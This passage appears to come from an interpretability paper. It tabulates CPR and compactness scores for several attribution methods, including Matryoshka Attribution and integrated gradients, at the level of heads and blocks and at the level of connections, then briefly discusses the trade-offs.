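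| Method | Heads and blocks: CPR | Heads and blocks: compactness | Connections: CPR | Connections: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.15 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.59 | 0.83 |

On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution barely leads for heads and blocks, and it falls behind integrated gradients for connections, where it set its record. A variant that trains more often on small sets closed most of that gap and still had a CPR of 6.29. Gradient × input scores poorly on both measures, so the flaws of CPR don't explain its failure on heads and blocks.
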